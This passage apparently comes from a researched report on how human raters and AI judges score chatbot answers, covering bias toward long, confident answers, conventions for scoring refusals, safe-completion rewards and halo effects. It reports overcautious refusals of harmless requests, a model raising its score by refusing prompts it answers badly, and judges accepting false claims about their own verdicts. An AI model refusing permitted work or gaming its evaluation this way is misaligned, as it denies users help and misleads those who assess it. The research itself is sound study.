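One answer with major errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress and practising "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. The crowdworkers still rated answers with major errors above correct answers half as long. The 55-point gap gives the false answer an expected win rate of about 58%, counting a tie as half a win. The experts ranked the false answers below all the correct ones in the table. GPT-4 penalised false facts, but it penalised bad grammar more, so it rated a false answer in good English above a true one in bad English.

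The crowdworkers' ratings are close together partly because they called more ties than the AI judges did. Their choices matched the experts' only slightly more often than chance would predict, which suggests that many weren't reading closely. The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their ratings are less certain. The prompt for the AI judges listed level of detail as a criterion, so some of the AI judges' preference for longer answers was intended.

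### Is there one helpful style?

Findeis and colleagues also measured which traits people's choices favour, using a score called strength that runs from −1 to 1. To calculate it, they took how well the choices match a trait beyond chance and multiplied that by the share of pairs in which one answer shows more of the trait. In 10,000 English conversations from Arena, structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16) scored highest, followed by factual correctness (0.11). Confident statements scored 0.10, while acknowledging limits or uncertainty scored −0.05.

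These numbers are correlations, and the traits overlap. An AI annotator also judged which answer was more factually correct, and it may have overrated the accuracy of confident answers, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did.

In the MultiPref dataset, experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all judged the same pairs, which allows a fairer comparison between kinds of rater. They favoured similar traits to different degrees. The preference for verbosity had a strength of 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert choices, 0.37 in both non-expert sets and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. The three groups ranked in the same order for structured formatting and formal language. This may be because non-experts and AI judges rely more on simple cues.

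Participants in PRISM, the international dataset in which people rated longer answers higher, also favoured confidence and factual correctness, but they preferred more polite and less casual language than Arena's voters did. This difference may have more to do with the topics than with the people, because PRISM concentrates on controversial subjects, and someone who enjoys a joke in a conversation about films may not want one in a conversation about abortion.

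Many groups of raters like long, structured, confident answers, but that style isn't always helpful. The preference for markdown was much weaker in creative writing, and the right tone seems to vary with the conversation. A chatbot trained on Arena votes could easily sound too casual to someone discussing the topics in PRISM.

### What raters' explanations can show

Annotators' explanations suggest that style matters much less than these studies imply. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to HelpSteer, annotators chose between two answers and explained why in writing. A language model classified about 6,600 of these explanations, and only 5.9% mentioned stylistic factors. The researchers took this as a sign that their instructions to focus on substance had worked.

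Arena's voters get no guidance like the annotators' instructions, which may well have helped. Annotators had to put correctness and following the user's instructions ahead of formatting, search the internet when they were unsure of a fact, and prefer the response that expressed uncertainty when a question had no definite answer.

But the "stylistic" category covered only tone and persuasiveness, such as whether an answer was friendly, funny or authoritative. The researchers counted structure (13.5% of the explanations) and concision (19.7%) under other categories. The guidelines told annotators to prefer better formatting when the user hadn't requested a particular format, so at least some of formatting's influence was intended.

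People often don't know what influenced them. In an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found something similar with AI answers. Fifty people chose between pairs of answers and explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed the swap 91% of the time. One participant had picked an answer that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" with Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

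Some of the other explanations matched the person's original choice, so they weren't all made up on the spot. Many of the preferences may also have been weak to begin with. The experiment shows that a plausible explanation can be wrong, but it doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary rating work.

An AI judge's explanation can be just as unreliable. Wu and Aji found that GPT-4 sometimes identified major factual errors in an answer and still preferred it to a short correct one. Wu also falsely told AI judges that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time when its earlier reasoning was still in the conversation, but 51.7% when its first reply had contained only its choice.

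Even an honest explanation can hide the effect of confident wording. An annotator who misses an error because the answer sounds confident will sincerely write that the answer was more accurate. Correctness came up in 61.4% of the HelpSteer2-Preference explanations and authoritativeness in 0.3%. Those figures could arise if confident wording had no effect on the ratings, or if it affected them by making answers seem correct. To tell which, researchers have to vary how confident the wording is without changing the facts, and see whether the ratings change.

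## How do safety preferences and refusals enter the score?

Someone asks a chatbot which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, and it replies that it can't help with that. One rater gives the reply the lowest score because the user got nothing they asked for. Another thinks the chatbot was right to be careful and gives it the highest. Both scores are defensible if the rubric's only criterion is "useful and helpful". Unless the rubric specifies how to score a refusal, raters will score it according to their own views of safety.

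### Three ways to score a refusal

Suppose a model receives 100 prompts, answers 90 of them and refuses 10. Its answers average 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. If every refusal scores 1, the mean over all 100 prompts is 3.88. If every refusal scores 5, the mean is 4.28. If the evaluators leave refusals out, the mean is 4.20.

When refusals count, the general formula is

mean = (1 − *r*) × *m* + *r* × *k*

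where *r* is the share of prompts refused, *m* is the average score of the answers and *k* is the score for a refusal. Changing *k* from 1 to 5 raises the mean by 4*r*, or 0.4 for a model that refuses a tenth of its prompts. That can easily decide a ranking. A rival that answers all 100 prompts with an average of 4.1 wins if refusals score 1, and loses if they score 5 or the evaluators leave them out.

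The convention also determines what a developer gains when the model refuses more often. Suppose the model's ten worst answers average 2.4, and its next version refuses those ten prompts too.

| Score for a refusal | Mean with 10 refusals | Mean with 20 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.88 | 3.74 |
| 5 | 4.28 | 4.54 |
| Left out | 4.20 | 4.43 |

Leaving refusals out of the average lets a model raise its score by declining the questions it answers badly. All three conventions also treat every refusal alike, so refusing to write a phishing email scores the same as refusing to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, even though the second refusal prevents no harm.

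### Separating help from harm

Anthropic met this conflict early, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*. Besides the helpfulness choices described above, it collected a second set of comparisons in which crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and marked the more harmful answer. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, so the two preferences partly conflicted. Anthropic then trained a reward model on both sets together, which again combined the two preferences in a single score.

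OpenAI changed its labellers' priorities partway through the project that produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that labellers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when ranking answers for training, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The evaluation instructions in the appendix allow an exception if one answer is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. The same refusal could therefore lose a comparison in the training data and win it in the evaluation. The researchers stated the change openly, but someone who saw only "labellers preferred this answer" would not know which priorities the labellers had used.

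Later projects trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. In *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta combined the two. The safety score became the reward if the prompt was tagged as potentially unsafe or the answer's safety score fell below 0.15. Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score. The helpfulness score therefore had no effect on the reward for tagged prompts.

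Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had annotators rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a "cost" model on the harmlessness rankings. They then trained the chatbot to maximize reward while keeping its average cost under a limit. Training gives cost more weight when the chatbot exceeds the limit and less when it is well below. The relative weight of help and harm therefore doesn't have to be fixed in advance, although someone still has to choose the limit.

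### Help within safety limits

OpenAI adopted a different combination for GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This made them sensitive to wording. For example, o3 gave full electrical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused to give the same information when the request sounded slightly more suspicious.

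The newer method, called safe-completion training, rates the answer instead of the intent:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The invented numbers below show why multiplying them differs from adding them.

| Answer to a risky request | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
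| Refusal with useful safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

If a score adds helpfulness and safety ratings, a bare refusal gets most of the available points just for being safe. Multiplying the ratings instead gives almost no points to either a bare refusal or instructions that are useful but dangerous.

An answer can score well on the helpfulness half of this reward through "direct" help with the task or through "indirect" help, such as a clear reason for refusing and a constructive alternative. A good refusal therefore earns credit by design, not through leakage. But the same paper defines helpfulness more narrowly when it tests the finished models, as usefulness for the user's stated goal on a scale from 1 to 4. A well-explained refusal might score high on the training measure and low on the test measure, though both are called helpfulness.

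The test also averages helpfulness over safe answers only, which affects the comparison between old and new models. For example, on ten risky prompts, a refusal-trained model might answer five fully but unsafely, which would score 4 each for usefulness, and refuse the other five, scoring 1 each. A safe-completion model might give ten safe partial answers, scoring 2.5 each. Both models average 2.5 over all ten prompts, but the refusal-trained model averages only 1 over its safe answers. OpenAI tested its models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, and Yuan and colleagues report a substantial gain in helpfulness. Some of that gain could come from excluding the older model's useful but unsafe answers. Excluding them is reasonable if unsafe help should count for nothing, but a gain measured this way doesn't necessarily mean that users got more of what they asked for.

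OpenAI had also moved the line between safe and unsafe answers. Its old policy on wrongdoing was based on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions. The new one is based on whether the answer would make harm meaningfully easier, so a broad overview of how car thieves work is now acceptable. When a policy edit reclassifies an unsafe answer as safe, that answer enters the helpfulness average, which can then change even though the answers and the helpfulness rubric have stayed the same. A team that tracks versions of only the helpfulness instructions would miss this rubric drift because it starts in a different rubric.

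### How users and judges treat refusals

Users rarely vote for refusals. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 Chatbot Arena votes on conversations with a single user message. A classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled answers separated ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or morality, from technical refusals, which cite a limitation such as a lack of live data. Normal answers won 36% of their comparisons. Ethical refusals won 8% of theirs, and only 4% of those against normal answers.

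Those votes may be good judgements of helpfulness. A moderation tool from OpenAI flagged only 30% of the prompts behind the ethical refusals, and the rest included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusing a request for a joke on ethical grounds doesn't help the user. But ethical refusals did only slightly better when the tool flagged the prompt, winning 11% of the time instead of 7%. On prompts flagged as illicit, refusals won 15% of the time and tied 51% of the time, though many of those ties may have been between two refusals. A developer who trained on these votes without correction would push a model away from refusing, including in cases where it should refuse.

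AI judges are more lenient. In a companion study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch gave the same pairs to GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B.

| | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answers, wins / losses | 36% / 33% | 46% / 44% | 50% / 47% |
| Ethical refusals, wins / losses | 8% / 51% | 31% / 50% | 27% / 58% |
| Technical refusals, wins / losses | 16% / 46% | 27% / 59% | 24% / 66% |
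| Adjusted effect of an ethical refusal on win rate | −32 points | −12 points | −23 points |
| Adjusted effect of a technical refusal on win rate | −20 points | −20 points | −29 points |

The jump from 8% to 31% exaggerates the difference between users and judges, because users declared many more ties. The adjusted effects are a fairer comparison because they account for the answer's length, its similarity to the prompt and the kind of answer it was compared with. By that measure, GPT-4o penalised ethical refusals less than half as much as users did, and Llama about three-quarters as much.

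The judges were lenient towards ethical refusals but not technical ones, which counts against the explanation that they are lenient because they don't need the answer themselves. Pasch suspects that safety training taught them to treat ethical refusals as good behaviour. This fits the pattern, although the study could not examine how either model was trained. The judges used Zheng and colleagues' standard prompt, which lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but not safety. Extra credit for a safety-minded refusal is therefore probably a safety preference leaking into the score. Both models are now old, and newer judges may treat refusals differently.

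Judges that are more lenient toward refusals can still prefer answers that comply. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied answer pairs from the MultiPref dataset on which human annotators had disagreed, all with prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. When one answer complied and the other refused, the AI judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

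When both answers refused, the wording strongly affected which one won. A refusal that urged the user to seek professional help won 77% of comparisons with refusals that didn't. One that proposed some other solution won 74%, and one that criticised the user's request or values won 65%. Refusals that plainly stated an inability to comply won only 22%. Advice can help someone in distress, so part of this preference may be legitimate, but it is harder to see how criticising the user helps. People had disagreed about these pairs, so there was no agreed right answer, but a developer whose policy is to refuse briefly would still lose most of them.

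The same problem appears in WildBench, a published benchmark built from real user requests. Zhang and colleagues read the 50 prompts that their model predicted would divide people most. In 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse. The benchmark's judge preferred the complying answer every time.

People's reactions also depend on how a chatbot declines. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a user study of chatbot guardrails, flat refusals drew the most negative reactions, and partial compliance drew reactions closest to those for full compliance. The type of response explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found it, while the intent behind the request explained less than 0.1%. If those participants had been annotators, their safety ratings would have depended more on how the chatbot replied than on whether the request was dangerous.

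Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) were more satisfied with hallucinations, answers the AI made up, than with refusals. Adding an explanation to infrequent refusals raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, which is still low. The AI refused because it could not answer, not because it considered the request unsafe. Even so, a model trained on such satisfaction ratings would learn to guess.

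### When an apology looks like safety

The reverse also happens, when polite wording raises a score meant to measure safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 AI judges which of two answers was safer. In one test, both answers contained the same full text, but one began with an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond. One example was a set of tweets claiming that aircraft trails are a secret spraying programme. The apology removed none of the misinformation, so the right verdict was a tie.

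Most of the judges preferred the apologetic version, but they differed widely, which an average across judges would have hidden. The share of verdicts in its favour minus the share against was 97 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo and 83 for GPT-4o. Command R Plus, from the AI company Cohere, was almost unaffected at −2, while the smaller Command R favoured the other version, at −49.

The effect was smaller in a more realistic test, where the judges compared answers from two different models. Adding apologies to one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 points, which is still enough to reverse many rankings. Judges that agreed more with human annotators were not reliably less affected by apologies, because apologies, like length, can correlate with the labels in a test set.

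Apologies are no longer a good clue that a model has refused. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 0% to 4%. A judge that still treats an apology as a sign of safety would tend to underrate the newer models. As in the earlier example of the longer chatbot, this would be an existing leak that began to matter more, rather than drift.

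Li and colleagues also found that 39% of refusals provided a safer alternative, such as general safety information instead of the requested instructions. Another common response was only to offer help with something else. A rubric with a single score for "refusal" gives both of these the same score as a one-line "no".

### What happens after a refusal

A vote records which answer someone preferred, but not whether a refusal made them leave. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) estimated that effect from public logs of real conversations with 15 models. Chatbots generate text partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this chance variation as a natural experiment and measured re-engagement, meaning whether the user sent another message after the chatbot's first reply.

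People who send risky prompts are less likely to continue a conversation whatever the chatbot says, so simply comparing conversations with and without refusals would mislead. Kireyev therefore compared conversations whose opening messages had similar content and similar scores from a moderation tool. For Koala 13B, an early open model, this reduced the apparent drop in users continuing after a refusal from 21 percentage points to 3.

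The study reports 13 main estimates, each for one model in one collection of conversations. In seven of them, refusals reduced re-engagement by 2.9 to 17.4 points. The other six were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The largest loss was for the original GPT-4 from March 2023, and the losses for two later GPT-4 versions were 13.4 and 9.8 points.

These estimates are causal only if nothing outside the measured content and risk score affects both the chance of a refusal and the chance that the user leaves. A prompt written to trick the model, for example, might affect both. For six of the 13 estimates, a hidden influence would have to change the odds of refusal more than threefold to overturn the result, while a weaker one could overturn the others. The effect also depends on who is using the model. GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in general traffic but 2.9 in a collection with extra risky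 prompts.

Re-engagement does not necessarily mean that a response was helpful, as the estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo illustrates. Refusals appeared to raise its re-engagement by 8.2 points, although the uncertainty ranged from a loss of 5.9 to a gain of 22.2. After a refusal, 41% of users' next messages were empty, which made the chatbot try again. Of the messages with text, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request because the users had not got what they wanted.

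A good answer can also end a conversation. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg and gets a clear answer has no reason to write again, but they do if the chatbot leaves out half the answer. And if a refusal makes someone abandon a plan to hurt another person, the lost message is a success. Kireyev treats the loss as a drawback to weigh against the benefits of refusing harmful requests, and warns against optimising for engagement alone. The measure is useful for seeing how refusals affect a service, but it is also ambiguous, so it can't settle what a refusal should score for helpfulness.

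### Should harmful help count as help?

Scoring help and safety separately avoids giving a refusal a single value and can reveal changes that a combined score hides. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran three OpenAI models through 14 scripted conversations about emotional problems and used an automated platform to score 2,100 replies on six qualities. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, the score for detecting a crisis rose from 8.41 to 9.20 out of 10, while the score for avoiding harmful or overreaching advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28.

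The weighted total rose only slightly, from 9.07 to 9.20, and the difference across the three models was not statistically significant. Crisis detection, weighted at 30%, added about 0.24 to the total, while advice safety, weighted at 20%, subtracted about 0.08. A developer who saw only the total could have concluded that nothing important had happened. The separate figures come from one AI-based scoring system, so another judge might find larger or smaller changes.

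A serious objection to separate scores is that a scale measures the wrong thing if it gives instructions for making a nerve agent full marks for helpfulness. A critic could say that such an answer is not "very helpful but unsafe", because helping someone commit mass murder is not a good quality that safety happens to outweigh. Such a scale is also risky in practice, because a model later trained on the helpfulness scores alone will assist with anything.

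The objection is persuasive about what developers should reward, but it is a weaker argument for recording only one number. Under OpenAI's formula, a reward of 0.1 could come from a useless but safe refusal (0.1 × 1) or from a complete answer that is mostly unsafe (1 × 0.1), and those problems need opposite fixes. Developers can record both scores, multiply them afterwards and still give dangerous instructions no credit. Keeping both scores also lets them recalculate old results when the safety policy changes, which they cannot do from a single stored number.

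It also matters who would suffer the harm. If someone asks for a safe dose of a medicine and the answer gives a dangerous one, the answer has failed at the task, so the error belongs in the helpfulness score. If someone asks for a convincing phishing email and gets one, the answer has done what they wanted, and the victims are other people. The rubric's writers must then either define helpfulness as serving the request and leave the harm to the safety score, or define it as giving help worth giving and score the email at the bottom of the scale. Either definition can work if raters know which one applies. But even if raters score helpfulness and safety separately, their overall impression of the answer can influence both scores.

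Refusals still need their own count under either definition. For the model that refused 10 of its 100 prompts, a developer could report an average score of 4.2 for the 90 answers, then say how many of the 10 refusals the safety policy required and how many were refusals of harmless requests.

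## Does scoring each dimension separately keep preferences apart?

To learn why an answer scored well, a developer can ask the rater for several scores instead of one. Each score covers a single dimension, such as correctness or presentation, and a formula combines them into a total. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues call this analytic scoring. A finer version, atomic scoring, replaces each scale with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer gives the right dose.

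Separate scores make a total much easier to explain, but they are less good at keeping preferences apart.

### What separate scores make visible

In this invented example, a rater scores two versions of a chatbot out of ten on three dimensions.

| Dimension | Weight | Old version | New version | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.5 | 7.0 | 6.6 | −0.20 |
| Completeness | 0.3 | 7.0 | 7.2 | +0.06 |
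| Presentation | 0.2 | 6.0 | 8.5 | +0.50 |
| Total | | 6.80 | 7.16 | +0.36 |

The new version gets the higher total, although its answers are slightly less accurate. The weights are also visible, so anyone can dispute them. If a colleague thinks presentation should not count, the team can raise the weight on correctness to 0.7 and recalculate from the same ratings. The new version then scores 6.78, below the old version's 7.00.

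Separate scores also help the team trace drift. If the total changed because someone edited the weights, applying the new weights to the old scores will reproduce the change. If the total changed while the answers and weights stayed the same, the rater must be scoring at least one dimension differently, and the team can see which.

A developer can ask the judge for every score in one request that contains the whole rubric, or send a separate request for each dimension, containing the answer and one criterion. A single request costs less, and seeing the whole rubric may help the judge avoid penalising the same fault twice. But a language model generates each score with the earlier ones in its context, so a harsh first score can lower the rest.

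### HelpSteer and HelpSteer2

Separate scores are easy to misread, as NVIDIA's HelpSteer data show. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) introduced a new dataset with the same five scores as the original, each from 0 to 4, and measured how closely the other four scores tracked the helpfulness score. The table also gives each score's standard deviation, which measures how much it varied between answers.

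| Dimension | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Standard deviation, HelpSteer | Standard deviation, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.27 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.76 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that verbosity and complexity had influenced the new annotators less, which they welcomed because a reward model trained on the data would be less likely to favour long answers. But little of this improvement was due to the rubric, which was one of the things that changed least. The new guidelines came mostly from the old ones, and annotators had scored the same dimensions separately both times.

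HelpSteer's prompts were workplace tasks such as summarising a document, and averaged about 2,500 characters. HelpSteer2's averaged about 700, and most came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. A single model wrote all of HelpSteer's answers, while several generations of models and some human writers wrote HelpSteer2's. HelpSteer2's answers were also three times as long on average, at 1,493 characters instead of 497. One more detail may improve a terse answer but add little to one that is already long.

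The annotation also became stricter. One person rated each HelpSteer answer, while at least three rated each HelpSteer2 answer, scoring the two answers to a prompt one after the other. The researchers kept the three sets of ratings that agreed best, and they and their contractor discarded about half of all the annotations. This should have reduced random error, which usually weakens correlations, so the link with correctness could have strengthened even if annotators cared no more about accuracy than before.

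A correlation also depends on how much the scores vary. In HelpSteer, each extra point of verbosity was associated with about 0.27 points more helpfulness. Even if this relationship had stayed the same in HelpSteer2, the different standard deviations would have lowered the correlation from 0.26 to 0.16, about half of the actual drop. The relationship also weakened, to about 0.10 points of helpfulness for each point of verbosity.

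Coherence's correlation with helpfulness fell, but each additional point of coherence was associated with 0.97 more points of helpfulness, up from 0.81. Nearly all of the new answers were coherent, so coherence could explain less of the variation in their helpfulness. None of these figures adjusts for the other dimensions, so they are not the weights in the weighted-sum model.

Correctness scores alone account for about 89% of the variance in HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores. Annotators may have rightly judged wrong answers unhelpful, or they may have formed one overall opinion of each response and based both scores on it. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) cite this correlation in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* when they warn that the correctness labels partly reflect something other than correctness.

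Scoring dimensions separately didn't guarantee a good reward model either. Wang and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on different datasets and tested it on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. The model trained on HelpSteer2 was 88.8% accurate, but the one trained on the original HelpSteer was only 66.1% accurate, below the 73.9% for Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, which have no dimension scores. The HelpSteer model did almost as well as the one trained on Anthropic's data on ordinary chat and fell behind mainly on safety and reasoning, which HelpSteer's workplace prompts probably covered poorly.

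### Style and the overall verdict

Some raters give both dimension scores and an overall verdict, so researchers can check whether the verdict follows from the scores. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test using Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers to 500 difficult questions with a baseline model's. The judge gave verdicts on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, as well as an overall preference, with no instructions on how to weigh the five.

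Across four judges, the average correlation between a model's style score and its overall score was 0.999. The correlation was 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and only 0.11 for conciseness.

The researchers then altered the answers of one high-scoring model. Making them sarcastic cut its score by 96%, and compressing them as far as possible cut it by 63%, even though conciseness was one of the five criteria. Changing one important fact in each answer cut the score by only 13%. These edits are hard to compare, since sarcasm affects every sentence while a single false fact leaves most of an answer intact. The compressed answers may also have lost useful explanation. Still, a judge that put correctness first should have lowered the score more for the false facts.

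These judges date from 2023 and 2024. The 0.999 figure is also for whole models, which ranged from a tiny one released in 2022 to GPT-4. A much stronger model tends to win on most dimensions, so the figure doesn't establish that style decided individual verdicts.

### Schematic adherence

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, returned to the same benchmark and looked at individual verdicts. They defined schematic adherence as the share of the variance in overall verdicts that the dimension scores explain. The calculation starts by finding the weights that best predict the judge's verdicts:

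*o*ᵢ = β₀ + β₁*f*ᵢ₁ + β₂*f*ᵢ₂ + … + βₖ*f*ᵢₖ + εᵢ

Here *o*ᵢ is the overall verdict on comparison *i*, and *f*ᵢ₁ to *f*ᵢₖ are the scores on the *k* dimensions. The βs are the fitted weights, plus a constant β₀, and εᵢ is the part of the verdict that the formula misses. Schematic adherence is then

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*o*ᵢ − *ô*ᵢ)² / Σ(*o*ᵢ − *ō*)²

where *ô*ᵢ is the predicted verdict and *ō* is the average verdict. A value of 1 means that the dimension scores predict every verdict exactly, and 0 means that they do no better than guessing the average each time. The researchers also fitted a formula with squared scores and products of pairs of scores, which could capture a judge that cares about style only when an answer is correct. They used whichever formula fitted better.

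| Judge | Schematic adherence |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.10–0.13 |

A low value means no single formula of this kind accurately predicts the judge's verdicts from its dimension scores. It doesn't prove that the judge ignored the rubric, because its instructions were to decide how much each dimension should count for each task. Suppose a judge bases its verdicts only on correctness for half the questions and only on style for the rest, and the two scores are unrelated and have equal variance. The judge has followed its instructions, but the best single formula gives each dimension a weight of one half and explains only 50% of the variance in its verdicts.

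However, changing weights are unlikely to explain the lowest values. Under the same assumptions, a judge that used only one dimension per question, and used each of the five for a fifth of the questions, would still score 0.20. Technical failures may partly explain DeepSeek-R1-32B's lower figure, because in two of the test settings 13% to 17% of its scores were unreadable and the researchers recorded them as "no preference". But QwQ-32B had less than 1% unreadable scores in one setting and still reached only about 0.40 without reasoning. The rest could be random error or a preference for something outside the five dimensions.

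A high value doesn't prove good judging either. A judge that copied its overall verdict into all five dimensions would score a perfect 1. Feuer and colleagues found signs of this, with rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of dimensions.

In the benchmark's final ranking, by contrast, the dimension scores explained 99.8% of the variance after the researchers had converted the verdicts into a score for each model. They argue that this conversion hides uncertainty about individual verdicts. It does, but combining hundreds of verdicts also cancels out random errors, so the ranking could be more reliable than the individual verdicts, though no less biased.

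*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) measures a judge's bias as √(1 − *R*²). GPT-4o-mini scores about 0.5 on this measure, and DeepSeek-R1-32B scores up to 0.95. The label "bias" is too strong when the prompt lets a judge change how it weights the dimensions from task to task, because some of the unexplained variance may come from following the prompt.

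### Halo and confused criteria

Halo occurs when a rater's overall impression makes separate scores more alike. For example, an annotator who likes an answer's tidy layout may rate it highly for correctness without checking any facts. Correlated scores alone don't prove halo, because a writer who knows a subject well will often be both accurate and complete. Researchers can test for halo by making a text worse in one respect and checking whether its scores for other qualities fall.

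Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether an LLM evaluator keeps criteria separate in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* They edited 1,000 short texts, such as summaries and paraphrases, in 18 ways each. Each edit should have affected only certain criteria, and 40 annotators checked this on a sample. GPT-3.5 then scored the original and edited texts on eleven criteria. The table shows the average drop, in points, in four of the scores after three of the edits.

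| Edit | Grammar | Simplicity | Agreement with the source | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.30 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| A fact that conflicts with the source | 2.78 | 2.54 | 3.68 | 2.52 |
| A missing sentence | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

In one text, a summary of a conversation about tablets, the edit replaced the speaker's view that other brands were better with the claim that Apple was the best. The new sentence was grammatical, but edits like this lowered the grammar score by nearly three points. By contrast, removing a sentence hardly changed the informativeness score. The judge therefore penalized some faults under unrelated criteria and barely penalized another under the criterion it should have affected.

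GPT-4 detected the intended fault more reliably, but the fault also affected its other scores more. More detailed definitions made little difference, and instructions to consider only the stated criterion helped only slightly and unreliably. Similar patterns appeared even when the researchers left the criterion blank. These models seem to have relied on a general standard of their own, like the judges that barely responded to the reversed medical rubrics.

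Hu and colleagues asked about one criterion at a time, so writing several scores in one reply can't have caused this confusion. Judges newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may separate the criteria better, but the experiment shows that separate calls don't fully solve the problem.

### What separate calls change

Separate calls can still reduce halo, and the most direct evidence comes from essay marking. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026), independent researcher Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli audited 12 AI judges on 2,377 essays. The halo test used Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which scores essays separately on five skills.

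Sunkavalli first predicted each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity (how harshly it marks compared with a reference) and the difficulty of the skill. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. If a judge's residuals for two skills tend to rise and fall together across essays, the scores are more closely related than these three factors would predict. The audit measures halo as the average correlation between residuals for different skills.

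Six cheaper judges then scored 125 essays with one call per skill, which took 3,750 calls. Their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six showed a reduction. The result is encouraging, but Sunkavalli added the test after registering the main study plan and describes it as exploratory. Some of the drop could also be due to random error. When a single call produces all five scores, one random error can raise them all. Separate calls have separate errors, which make the scores look less related. The remaining 0.16 may not all be halo, since some writing skills do go together.

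It is still unclear whether AI judges show more halo than trained human markers. In the planned comparison, average halo was 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for the human markers, but the judges had marked Portuguese essays and the human markers English ones. When judges scored the English essays on the same traits as the human markers, the judges showed less halo. On one set of essays, the judges' median was 0.19, while the two human markers had 0.36 and 0.47. On another set, the judges' median was 0.37, and the human markers had 0.53 and 0.59.

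The second comparison is fairer, but the measure is unstable. The same human markers' halo values ranged from 0 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli fitted the prediction model to people alone, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when the model also included the judges. Sunkavalli therefore leaves the question open and warns against comparing halo values from studies that used different essays or calculations.

Reducing the halo effect doesn't necessarily bring a judge's scores closer to human ratings. Rao and Callison-Burch had three current judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek apply rubrics to essays, chat replies and other texts from seven benchmarks. The judges scored one criterion per call and then, eight days later, the whole rubric in one call.

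| Judge | Verdicts that differed between the two methods | Verdicts that changed when the single call was repeated | Change in accuracy with a single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | +1.5 points |
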